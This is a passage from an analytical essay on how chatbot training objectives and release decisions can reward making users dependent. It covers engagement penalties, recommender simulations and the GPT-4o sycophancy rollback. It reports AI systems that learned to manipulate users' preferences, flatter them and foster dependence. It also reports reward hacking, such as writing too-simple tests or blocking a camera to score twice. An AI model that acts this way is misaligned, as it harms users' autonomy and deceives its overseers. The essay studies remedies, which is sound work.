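when training counts every later session. The penalty needed to cancel this grows with the number of sessions that training counts:

| Later sessions counted | Smallest penalty that removes the incentive |
|---|---|
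| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.55 |
| No limit | 1.61 |

A company might find in a two-session test that a penalty of 0.45 works, and then train over many sessions with the same penalty. The chatbot would then create about 1.16 units of dependence, more than twice as much as in the two-session test with no penalty.

These figures assume that the company counts engagement once, in the session where the chatbot creates the dependence. If the habit raises use by d in the next session, by 0.8d in the one after and so on, and the company penalises that use too, the penalty accumulates along with the reward. A weight of about −0.38 is then enough, however many sessions training counts. This is a good reason to measure engagement over months. Measuring for longer doesn't help with the man who sends ten short messages a day, because his dependence adds very little to the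 minutes he spends.

Nobody seems to have measured β for a real chatbot, so the example can't say how large a penalty any company needs.

### Habit as a stock

Economists have long modelled habits that build up and fade. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treat past consumption as a stock. In a simple version, with c for today's consumption and δ for the share of the habit that fades,

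next period's stock = (1 − δ)·(today's stock) + c

A person gains more from consuming again when their stock of past consumption is larger, even if the habit leaves them worse off overall. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed user does not include this stock.

If 80% of a habit persists from one session to the next, the share lost, δ, is 0.2. A chatbot that adds the same small amount to the habit in every session will eventually build up a stock about five times that amount. A judge who compares single replies would see only the small amount.

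In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer foresees the habit and takes it into account. With a chatbot, the training objective may include reward from later sessions while the user is thinking about today's question. A user who did foresee the habit might give a lower rating to the reply that starts it, which would reduce the immediate reward for creating dependence.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) illustrates how such a stock of dependence can build up, using a simulation without any training. Simulated students consult an AI, and an evaluator updates their dependence score after each consultation. When students with a fixed "dependence" message received affirming replies, their score rose by an average of 0.42 each time. At that rate, a student goes from 0 to the maximum of 1 in three consultations. Nine students ended at the maximum, with no self-reliance left.

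That speed probably reflects the simulation more than how students behave, since 34 of these consultations contained only two distinct exchanges. Removing labels such as "dependence" from what the evaluator saw gave a more useful result. The evaluator then rated affirming replies as making students happier, rather than slightly less happy as before, but the increase in dependence hardly changed. Replies that raise both happiness and dependence could make dependence a source of reward if happier users give higher ratings.

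### Recommenders that learned to change their users

In simulations, recommenders have learned to make this sort of investment without being told to. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward each action will lead to. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. Following research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side's articles.

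In the simulation, a strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session estimating the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more left-wing. Then it switched to left-wing articles. Recommending a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lost about 0.3 clicks on average. Each later left-wing article could gain up to 0.35, because the simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%.

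The recommender did the reverse to right-wing users and used the same strategy on users who weren't part of its training. It left the centrist alone because its recommendations couldn't shift that user's preferences.

The result is worrying because the manipulation gained so little, yet training produced it every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the experiment. A crude rule earned similar reward by recommending articles at random for the first ten, then keeping to the source with the most clicks per recommendation.

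That recommender earned its reward from clicks, so a zero weight on clicks would have removed its incentive. A simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, is closer to a chatbot trained on ratings. They call their reward "engagement", but it is how much the user values an item under their current preferences, which resembles a rating more than a count of minutes.

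They compared a myopic recommender, which maximised the value of the next item, with one trained to maximise value over the whole sequence. They also trained penalised versions, which earned reward for suiting two other sets of preferences as well: those the user started with, and the "natural" ones the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

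| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender's recommendations had the highest value when judged by users' current preferences, but slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty on changing users worked well on the long-horizon recommender, though it reduced the value by current preferences by about 30%. A penalty on use would not have the same effect.

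Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, and say they did this so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulation therefore shows that training can produce such strategies, but not how often it would do so with real people.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about an AI system that can permanently change a person's preferences. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that adds up reward as the person feels it at the time has an incentive to make the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead. In one of their examples, Bob rates his first dose of conspiracy theories at −100 and, once converted, rates each later dose at +100. Converting him therefore yields a total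 reward of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third.

### Chatbots trained over many turns

Chatbot developers have begun to train over longer stretches of conversation too. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents on conversations in which each turn can earn its own reward. One of its schemes, "reward-to-go", credits a turn with the discounted rewards of the turns that follow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reply that earns nothing itself but leads to one point in each of the next two turns gets 1.71 points of credit.

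*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) covers conversations in which only an outcome earns reward, such as a completed task, a resolved problem or a purchase. None of these outcomes measures engagement. But renewing a subscription is a purchase, and a person who can't manage without a chatbot is likely to renew.

The choice of training users matters as much as the horizon. *RLVER* (2025) trains an empathetic chatbot on the changing emotion scores of simulated users. A receptive simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even if the chatbot ignores what the user came for, while a more challenging one responds well only when the chatbot addresses the user's goals. Training with receptive users could therefore teach a chatbot to soothe people without addressing their goals.

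All three methods give earlier turns of a conversation credit for later reward. The mathematics would be the same if the turns were weeks apart, but a company would then need real users it could follow for months, or simulated users who become dependent as real people do. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising chatbots for well-being, says ordinary preference training relies on people's choices within single sessions. If a company trains only in that way, the ratings users give next month probably do little to reinforce behaviour that makes them dependent now.

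### Training on one response at a time

A company can close that route by never crediting a reply with later reward. In the two-session example, this sets γ to zero, so the best choice becomes d = max(0, w). Any zero or negative weight then removes the incentive to create dependence.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method along these lines. The system maximises the reward for its next action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later:

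reward = immediate reward + approval

The overseer must judge the action before seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a system has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary system that adds up future rewards has one on all of them.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, which made the second step easy. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. In a small grid world, where a system could block a camera to score twice, it learned to do so only when training counted rewards far enough into the future. Creating dependence follows the same pattern as both tricks, because an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

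The method does not prevent undesirable replies that are rewarded immediately, such as flattery, an example given by Farquhar and colleagues. If a reply that creates dependence also pleases the user immediately and adds 0.2d to the first rating, one-session training with a zero weight on engagement leads to d = 0.2. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to exploit dependent simulated users in much the same way, without any reward from a later session.

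Short-horizon training can also reward dependence that brings no immediate benefit, if dependent users rate every response higher. Suppose that everyone slightly prefers a plain reply to a clinging one:

| | Plain reply | Clinging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent user | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Dependent user | 4.6 | 4.5 |

A company tests a plain chatbot and a clingy one on separate groups of users. After several months, 10% of the plain chatbot's users are dependent, compared with 80% of the clingy one's. The plain chatbot's average rating is 4.06, and the clingy one's is 4.38. Training on these averages will favour the clingy replies, although each user would have preferred the plain ones. Comparing two replies to the same message from the same person avoids this mistake.

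In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a simulated agent chose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating reduced its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only immediate reward counted and the agent should have learned never to cooperate. In three of five Q-learning runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for earlier cooperation, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current action.

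The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. For chatbots, this would mean training each version on users whose habits another version had formed. Swapping worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news feed. A discount factor of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and an auditor would also need to know whose ratings the company compared.

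### What a short horizon gives up

Training a chatbot one response at a time, so that it ignores later reward, might also make it less able to carry out long tasks and recover from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from training over many turns came mainly from these two abilities, not from consistently better single steps.

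A chatbot trained on immediate feedback may also serve people worse by their own later judgement. In a study for *RLHS* (2025), people used a chatbot to learn about products, rated it, and rated it again after they learned more about how their choice turned out. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had marginally higher ratings at first, but they dropped sharply the second time. The paper's own method, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge a response, reduced the problem.

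Hindsight works well for a purchase because a disappointed buyer knows that the product was wrong. Dependence is harder to judge this way, since someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may be grateful for the replies that caused it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note more generally that judging by a person's final preferences leaves a system free to change them. Farquhar and colleagues are also wary of hindsight, because they found that their own method stopped preventing multi-step tricks when approval came from running a plan forward and scoring the result.

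Whether a longer horizon is better depends partly on the sign of β. A long horizon rewards dependence if dependent users become more generous raters, but if they become resentful, only a long horizon accounts for their lower later ratings. Suppose that a clinging reply adds 0.2d to today's rating and subtracts 0.3d from the next. Training on one session then leads to d = 0.2, while training on two leads to d = 0. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern with clickbait, which increases clicks immediately but reduces trust later, and they note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

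### Ignoring reward that arrives through dependence

A more selective remedy is to count later ratings in training except where dependence has raised them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and dependence seems to qualify too.

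To score an action, the developer first estimates how the delicate part would have developed under some default action. The developer then calculates the later rewards using that estimate, whatever the system actually did. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the reply to dependence and keeps the other arrows.

The benefit shows if the chatbot can also teach. Suppose that an amount of teaching t costs t²/2 in ratings now and adds 0.6t to the next rating, because a more capable user asks better questions and gets more from the answers. Teaching takes time too, so the engagement measure is now d + t. With β and γ as before:

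| Training | Dependence (d) | Teaching (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts both sessions, w = 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Counts both sessions, w = −0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Counts one session, w = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores later reward through dependence, w = 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

Penalising engagement removes dependence but also most of the teaching, and looking only one session ahead removes dependence and all of the teaching. The path-specific objective removes dependence, keeps all of the teaching and needs no penalty. *MONA* could achieve the same if the overseer approved of teaching in advance and recognised needless reassurance. But if clinging replies also add 0.2d to today's rating, d rises by 0.2 in every row, because none of these remedies changes an immediate reward.

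Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. When a person blocks the short path, an ordinary agent pushes them into the river and collects 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the second agent takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way would have no incentive to make users dependent in order to improve its later ratings. But it would adapt to users who were already dependent, and would have no incentive to help them become less dependent.

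They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. The method slowed the drift in readers' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes people safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unlikely to go wrong as a side effect. Dependence on a useful chatbot may well be unstable in this sense, since people come to rely on things that work.

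The designer also has to choose the default, and the easiest choice is the user as they were at the start. Everitt and colleagues suggest something close to this for feeds, where the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would have made. For chatbots, a reward model trained on outside raters' judgments and then frozen has a similar effect, because the user's growing dependence can't change its scores. This protection weakens if the company keeps retraining the reward model on ratings from people who use the chatbot every day.

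A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a system relying on someone's old tastes would give them poor recommendations if they became interested in politics on their own. Updating the model isn't easy either. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on months of simulated conversation, and all of them chose a user's outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain. The evidence of a change was typically a life event, and the user never stated the new preference.

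A more faithful default would be a simulation of how the user would have developed with a trusted, plainer chatbot. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect of one path, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Developers also need to observe the delicate part at least partially, which for dependence means measuring how well people manage without the chatbot.

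## Choosing which model to release

Training usually produces several versions of a chatbot, and the company chooses which one to release. If that choice depends on how often people come back, the sixth premise is false, because the company is selecting for engagement even if every version was trained with zero weight on it.

### Four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues list typical measures for each of their four levels of objective:

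| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts |
| Team goals | Whether 6 to 12 months of new features worked, judged against users who didn't get them | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch metrics | Whether to release one change, after a test of a week or two | Change in clicks, views or quality |
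| Ranking weights | Which post goes at the top of the feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A chatbot has a training objective instead of ranking weights. The requirement that the weight on engagement be zero or negative applies only to this objective, which is the bottom level, and the levels above it influence what goes into it.

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want the ranking weights that would maximise long-term retention, though finding them takes many large, long experiments. A platform could set the weight on minutes of use to zero and then choose every other weight for its effect on return visits. It could also select for retention through survey questions. Several platforms had models whose predictions of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but this depended on how the question was worded. A team could try ten wordings and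 keep the one that brought the most people back. Its objective would then consist of survey answers, and an inspector would find no engagement term in it. Meta's researchers did something similar when they chose hearts as a training signal partly because hearts predicted retention.

Launch tests also favour measures that change quickly. Two platforms used satisfaction surveys to judge launches, but most ranking changes didn't shift the answers enough to detect. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Clicks and visits are much easier to move. So a team that cares equally about satisfaction and visits may decide mostly on visits, because its tests detect changes in visits more clearly.

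### Releasing the best of ten

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on how companies compete for places in public chatbot rankings, reports that developers commonly finish training with several candidate models, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on such a ranking can decide which candidate they release, and a lead in return visits could do the same.

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot with zero weight on engagement. The share of users who return the next day varies by chance between versions, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The company releases the version with the highest return rate. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version has a return rate of about 51.5%.

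For the next update, the company trains ten variants of that version. Their return rates vary around 51.5%, and the highest is about 53.1%. After five updates, the average is 57.7%.

Training produced variants with higher return rates than the previous version as often as variants with lower ones, so it did not push the rate up. The company raised the rate by keeping one of the variants that scored highest, much as dairy farmers raise milk yields by breeding from their best cows.

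The average gain per update is m·σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' return rates, and m is how far the best candidate lies above the mean, in standard deviations, which depends on the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Gain per update if σ = 0.5 | Gain per update if σ = 1 | Gain after five updates if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
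| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Doubling the variation among candidates doubles the gain, while going from ten candidates to 100 raises it by only 63%.

We can express the effect of this choice as a weight on return visits. Suppose one round of training with a weight of w would raise the return rate by 10w points. Releasing the best of ten candidates then raises the return rate as much as a weight of +0.15 would, although an inspector would find a weight of zero in all ten objectives. With two candidates, the equivalent weight is about +0.06, and if all the candidates have the same return rate, it is zero.

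Dependence also rises if the candidates with more return visits tend to make users more dependent. If the correlation is 0.5 and dependence has a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, each update raises dependence by an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.15 points.

Error in the test could make the gains smaller, because the apparent winner may only have been lucky. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that identical copies of a model received different scores in a public ranking. If the error is as large as the true variation, the gain from choosing the best of ten versions falls from 1.54 points to 1.09. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily reduce this error. With 100,000 people trying each version, chance alone would shift a return rate near 50% by only about 0.16 points.

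The next round of training may also undo part of the gain. If each round undoes half of it, the return rate of the released versions levels off about 3.1 points above its starting level.

Some training methods automate this kind of selection. Krueger and colleagues describe population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They point out that the copying step can select directly for learners that raise their own scores by changing their users or surroundings.

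Choosing a model this way can also undo the protection that comes from training on one response at a time. That training doesn't reward a response for bringing the user back next week, but a two-week release test with real users counts the return visit.

### The GPT-4o update: OpenAI's account

The best-documented case of a release decision that went wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025.

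OpenAI often builds an update by testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them. This one combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down users give replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

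For example, suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery, and three changes add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points. Flattery still lowers the reward with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, each unit raises it by 0.2 points. A company that tested the changes one at a time would therefore miss the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Despite the testers' concerns, it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...", and later called this the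 wrong decision.

OpenAI trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests count those ratings too. If training on the ratings makes a model flatter people, and people give flattery a thumbs-up, a test that counts the ratings will score the flattery as an improvement.

The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns this raised. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

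Written rules had not prevented this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy.

In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people tire of. It is less clear that it would protect against dependence, because someone who can't manage without a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

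### The GPT-4o update: The New York Times's account

In November 2025, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added a detail about return visits. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

They report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them this was controversial because researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

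For the April update, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as "HH", and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. The most vocal users quickly complained, and by Sunday the company had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March. Staff who looked for the cause concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

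OpenAI's and the newspaper's accounts agree on the testers' doubts, the good results with users and the rollback. But only the newspaper reports that HH brought people back more often, based on what the four employees said. Users also preferred HH, so OpenAI might have chosen it even if nobody had counted return visits.

Going back one version may not have removed the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. In the best-of-ten example, restoring the previous version also removes only one update's gain in return visits and keeps all the earlier gains.

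Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that in October 2025, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 was colder, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with OpenAI's statement two months earlier that it didn't measure success by time spent, since the number of daily active users doesn't measure how long each person uses the product.

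### How strong the selection is

Release tests could gradually turn a chatbot into one that keeps people coming back, whatever its training rewarded. If a company releases only the updates that raise return visits, it is optimising for return visits by trial and error.

One objection is that choosing which model to release is too weak a process to matter much. Choosing one version out of ten provides at most 3.3 bits of information, and deciding whether to release a single update provides at most one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts a model using grades on far more replies. Choosing which model to release therefore can't produce a chatbot with an elaborate strategy for holding on to people.

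This is right about any single release. But if training on ratings already produces some clinging behaviour, selection only has to pick the version that clings most. There are also more decisions than releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and each could contain many separately tested adjustments. If return visits influenced which adjustments OpenAI kept, selection would be considerably stronger than the number of releases suggests. OpenAI has not said how it judged the adjustments.

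Another reply is that people return to a chatbot because it is useful, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for tracking return visits. If so, selecting for return visits mostly selects for usefulness.

How far this is true depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose that each candidate's return rate is the sum of a part due to help and a part due to clinging, and that the two vary independently. When the company picks the best of ten, the gain splits between them in proportion to their variances:

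| | Standard deviation, help | Standard deviation, clinging | Gain from help | Gain from clinging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates differ mainly in help | 1 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| Candidates are almost equally helpful | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

In the top row, 80% of the gain comes from help, and OpenAI's argument holds up well. In the bottom row, 80% comes from clinging. Help gives people as much reason to return as it does in the top row, but the candidate models no longer differ much in how helpful they are.

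The selection process the newspaper describes may have been closer to the bottom row. OpenAI first kept only the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. That is a sensible first step, but the remaining candidates have similar measured ability, so differences in personality are likely to have more influence on whether users come back. The same could happen across the industry if competing chatbots become about equally capable.

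A release test of only a week or two may add to the problem. It would end before the appeal of a relationship-seeking model, like those in Kirk and colleagues' trial, had faded, and before users had formed much of their attachment to it.

### What has changed since the rollback

OpenAI also replies that it has changed how it decides whether to launch a model. After the rollback, it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

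A/B tests can measure harm as well as popularity. The entry *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists early tests of GPT-5 in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people.

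The test has since become harder. Instead of judging one reply to a fixed conversation, OpenAI now simulates long conversations with a difficult user and counts the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July 2026, gives these results for emotional reliance:

| Model | Messages that comply |
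|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

The share of messages that broke the policies rose from 1.5% with GPT-5.4 to 8.5% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI chose these conversations because its models handled them badly, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower. It also tested recent versions of the older models, which may differ from the versions it originally released, so the table doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it launched GPT-5.5. Still, the results show that a newer model can be worse in this respect, which is a good reason to repeat the test for every release.

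OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also states that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age and sets stricter limits on emotional reliance for users under 18.

These tests are an improvement, since OpenAI had no launch test for emotional reliance in April 2025. They would probably catch a chatbot that tells a lonely person it is better company than their friends. They are less likely to catch one that answers one man's question about trains ten times a day, because each answer complies with the policies.

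A good score also doesn't rule out milder ways of keeping people talking. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, a trade press article from March 2026, describes users' complaints that ChatGPT had begun to end more replies with teasers about information it was holding back. The increase coincided with the update to GPT-5.4, the model with the best score in the table. The article doesn't establish what caused the increase, and the score is for the "thinking" version, which may not be the one users complained about. The article does note that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers.

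OpenAI can also forecast some effects of a release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and estimated how often the replies would break its rules. The method uses realistic conversations and exposes no users to the new model. However, the people in those conversations were talking to an older model, so the method can't show how the new one would change their habits.

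Other developers have published less about how they choose models. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Figures like these could help a company decide whether to release the next model, but the quoted passage doesn't describe them as a launch test.

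A test for emotional reliance can block the worst candidates, but a company can still choose the passing model with the highest return rate. OpenAI publishes its reliance scores but no minimum for passing, so outsiders can't tell how low a score must be to outweigh good results with users.

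## Constraints stronger than a sign

A company could replace the sign constraint with a limit on dependence itself. It would still maximise the remaining terms, F, but it would also require measured dependence, D, to stay at or below a chosen level c:

maximise F, subject to D ≤ c

With a limit, the company can use measurements to work out how large the penalty should be, which someone has to guess under a sign constraint.

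### A penalty that adjusts itself

A common way to enforce a limit is to subtract λ·D from the reward, where λ is a penalty that mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. After each measurement of dependence, the company updates it:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(D − c))

The step size, η, sets how fast the penalty, λ, changes. The penalty grows while dependence is above the limit and shrinks while dependence is below it. If dependence would stay below the limit even without the penalty, λ falls to zero. The weight on dependence is −λ, so it is always zero or negative. In that sense the limit includes a sign constraint, but on dependence rather than engagement.

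Suppose that a chatbot divides limited effort between help (h) and a behaviour that makes people dependent (v), and that users value the two equally:

maximise h + v, subject to h² + v² ≤ 1 and v ≤ 0.3

Without the limit on v, the best choice is 0.71 for both h and v. With the limit, v is 0.3 and h is √(1 − 0.09), or 0.954. To get the same result from a penalty, the company would train on h + (1 − λ)v. The score is highest when v/h equals 1 − λ, so λ has to be 1 − 0.3/0.954, or about 0.69.

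The company doesn't need to know this number in advance. In the table, the company starts with no penalty and uses a step size of 1. After the fifth measurement, users' tastes change, and v then counts twice as much in their ratings.

| Measurement | Ratings | Penalty (λ) | Dependence-forming behaviour (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + v | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | h + v | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 | h + v | 0.62 | 0.36 |
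| 4 | h + v | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 5 | h + v | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6 | h + 2v | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 7 | h + 2v | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| 8 | h + 2v | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| 9 | h + 2v | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| 10 | h + 2v | 1.68 | 0.30 |

The penalty now has to be about 1.69. A company that had fixed it at 0.69 would leave v at 0.80, which is higher than it was before any penalty.

The adjustment takes time, however. If each measurement takes three months, users spend about a year above the limit after their tastes change. A larger step doesn't always help. With η = 3 and the original ratings, the penalty overshoots, and v ends up alternating between 0 and about 0.6. Its average is exactly 0.3, so a company that reported only annual averages would appear to comply.

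The penalty also shows how much the company would gain by relaxing the limit. At λ = 0.69, raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.31 adds about 0.007 to ratings. An auditor who saw λ rise would know that the company had more reason to loosen the limit or measure dependence less carefully.

What the limit applies to matters a great deal. In the earlier example with flattery and hand-holding, only flattery took up measurable time, and a unit of hand-holding made people five times as dependent. Here are the results of two different limits:

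| Limit | Help | Flattery (minutes) | Hand-holding | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 3.46 |
| Minutes at most 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Dependence at most 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The limit on minutes makes dependence worse, just as a penalty on minutes did. The limit on dependence nearly eliminates hand-holding, even if nobody at the company has thought of hand-holding as a problem. This limit only requires a measure of dependence that rises when hand-holding does.

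An average can hide serious harm to a small group, so a company could instead limit the share of users with very high scores, or set separate limits for teenagers and for people who use the chatbot for companionship.

Someone also has to choose c. People don't depend on a chatbot before they first use it, so a ban on any increase would set the limit at zero and rule out some reliance that people are happy with. The choice is easier for skills, where a company could require that people do no worse without the chatbot than they did before they started using it.

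### Measuring dependence for a limit

The cheapest way to measure dependence is to ask people about it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users' answers to questions about separation distress differed by about 6 points out of 100 between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a company needs about 270 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and about 9,800 per version to detect a gap of one point. A large company can easily survey that many, but it has to wait weeks for attachment to form.

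Surveys become less trustworthy once the answers affect the reward. A chatbot that keeps telling people how independent they are might lower their dependence scores without making them any more independent. The company also writes the questions, and could word them so that few dependent people would agree with them.

A company can also ask for ratings later, once people know how things turned out. In the *RLHS* study, later ratings revealed the faults of a chatbot that had pleased its users at first. The necessary delay ranges from a day for advice about a train to a term for help with statistics. To detect dependence, the company would have to ask about the person as well as the advice, for example whether they could now solve a similar problem alone. Training on delayed ratings could still favour advice whose faults appear only after the ratings are collected.

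A test without the chatbot measures more directly whether people can manage alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the closest thing to such a test in training a mathematics tutor, but their simulated student could still see the conversation while answering. Testing real people takes much more time. An hour-long test for 1,000 users and 1,000 people in a comparison group, given before and after several months of use, would take 4,000 hours. If test scores counted in the reward, the chatbot might drill people for the test, much as the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example concentrates on what the school measures. The company would also have to ask people which skills they want to keep, because a translator, for example, may be glad to stop checking terms by hand.

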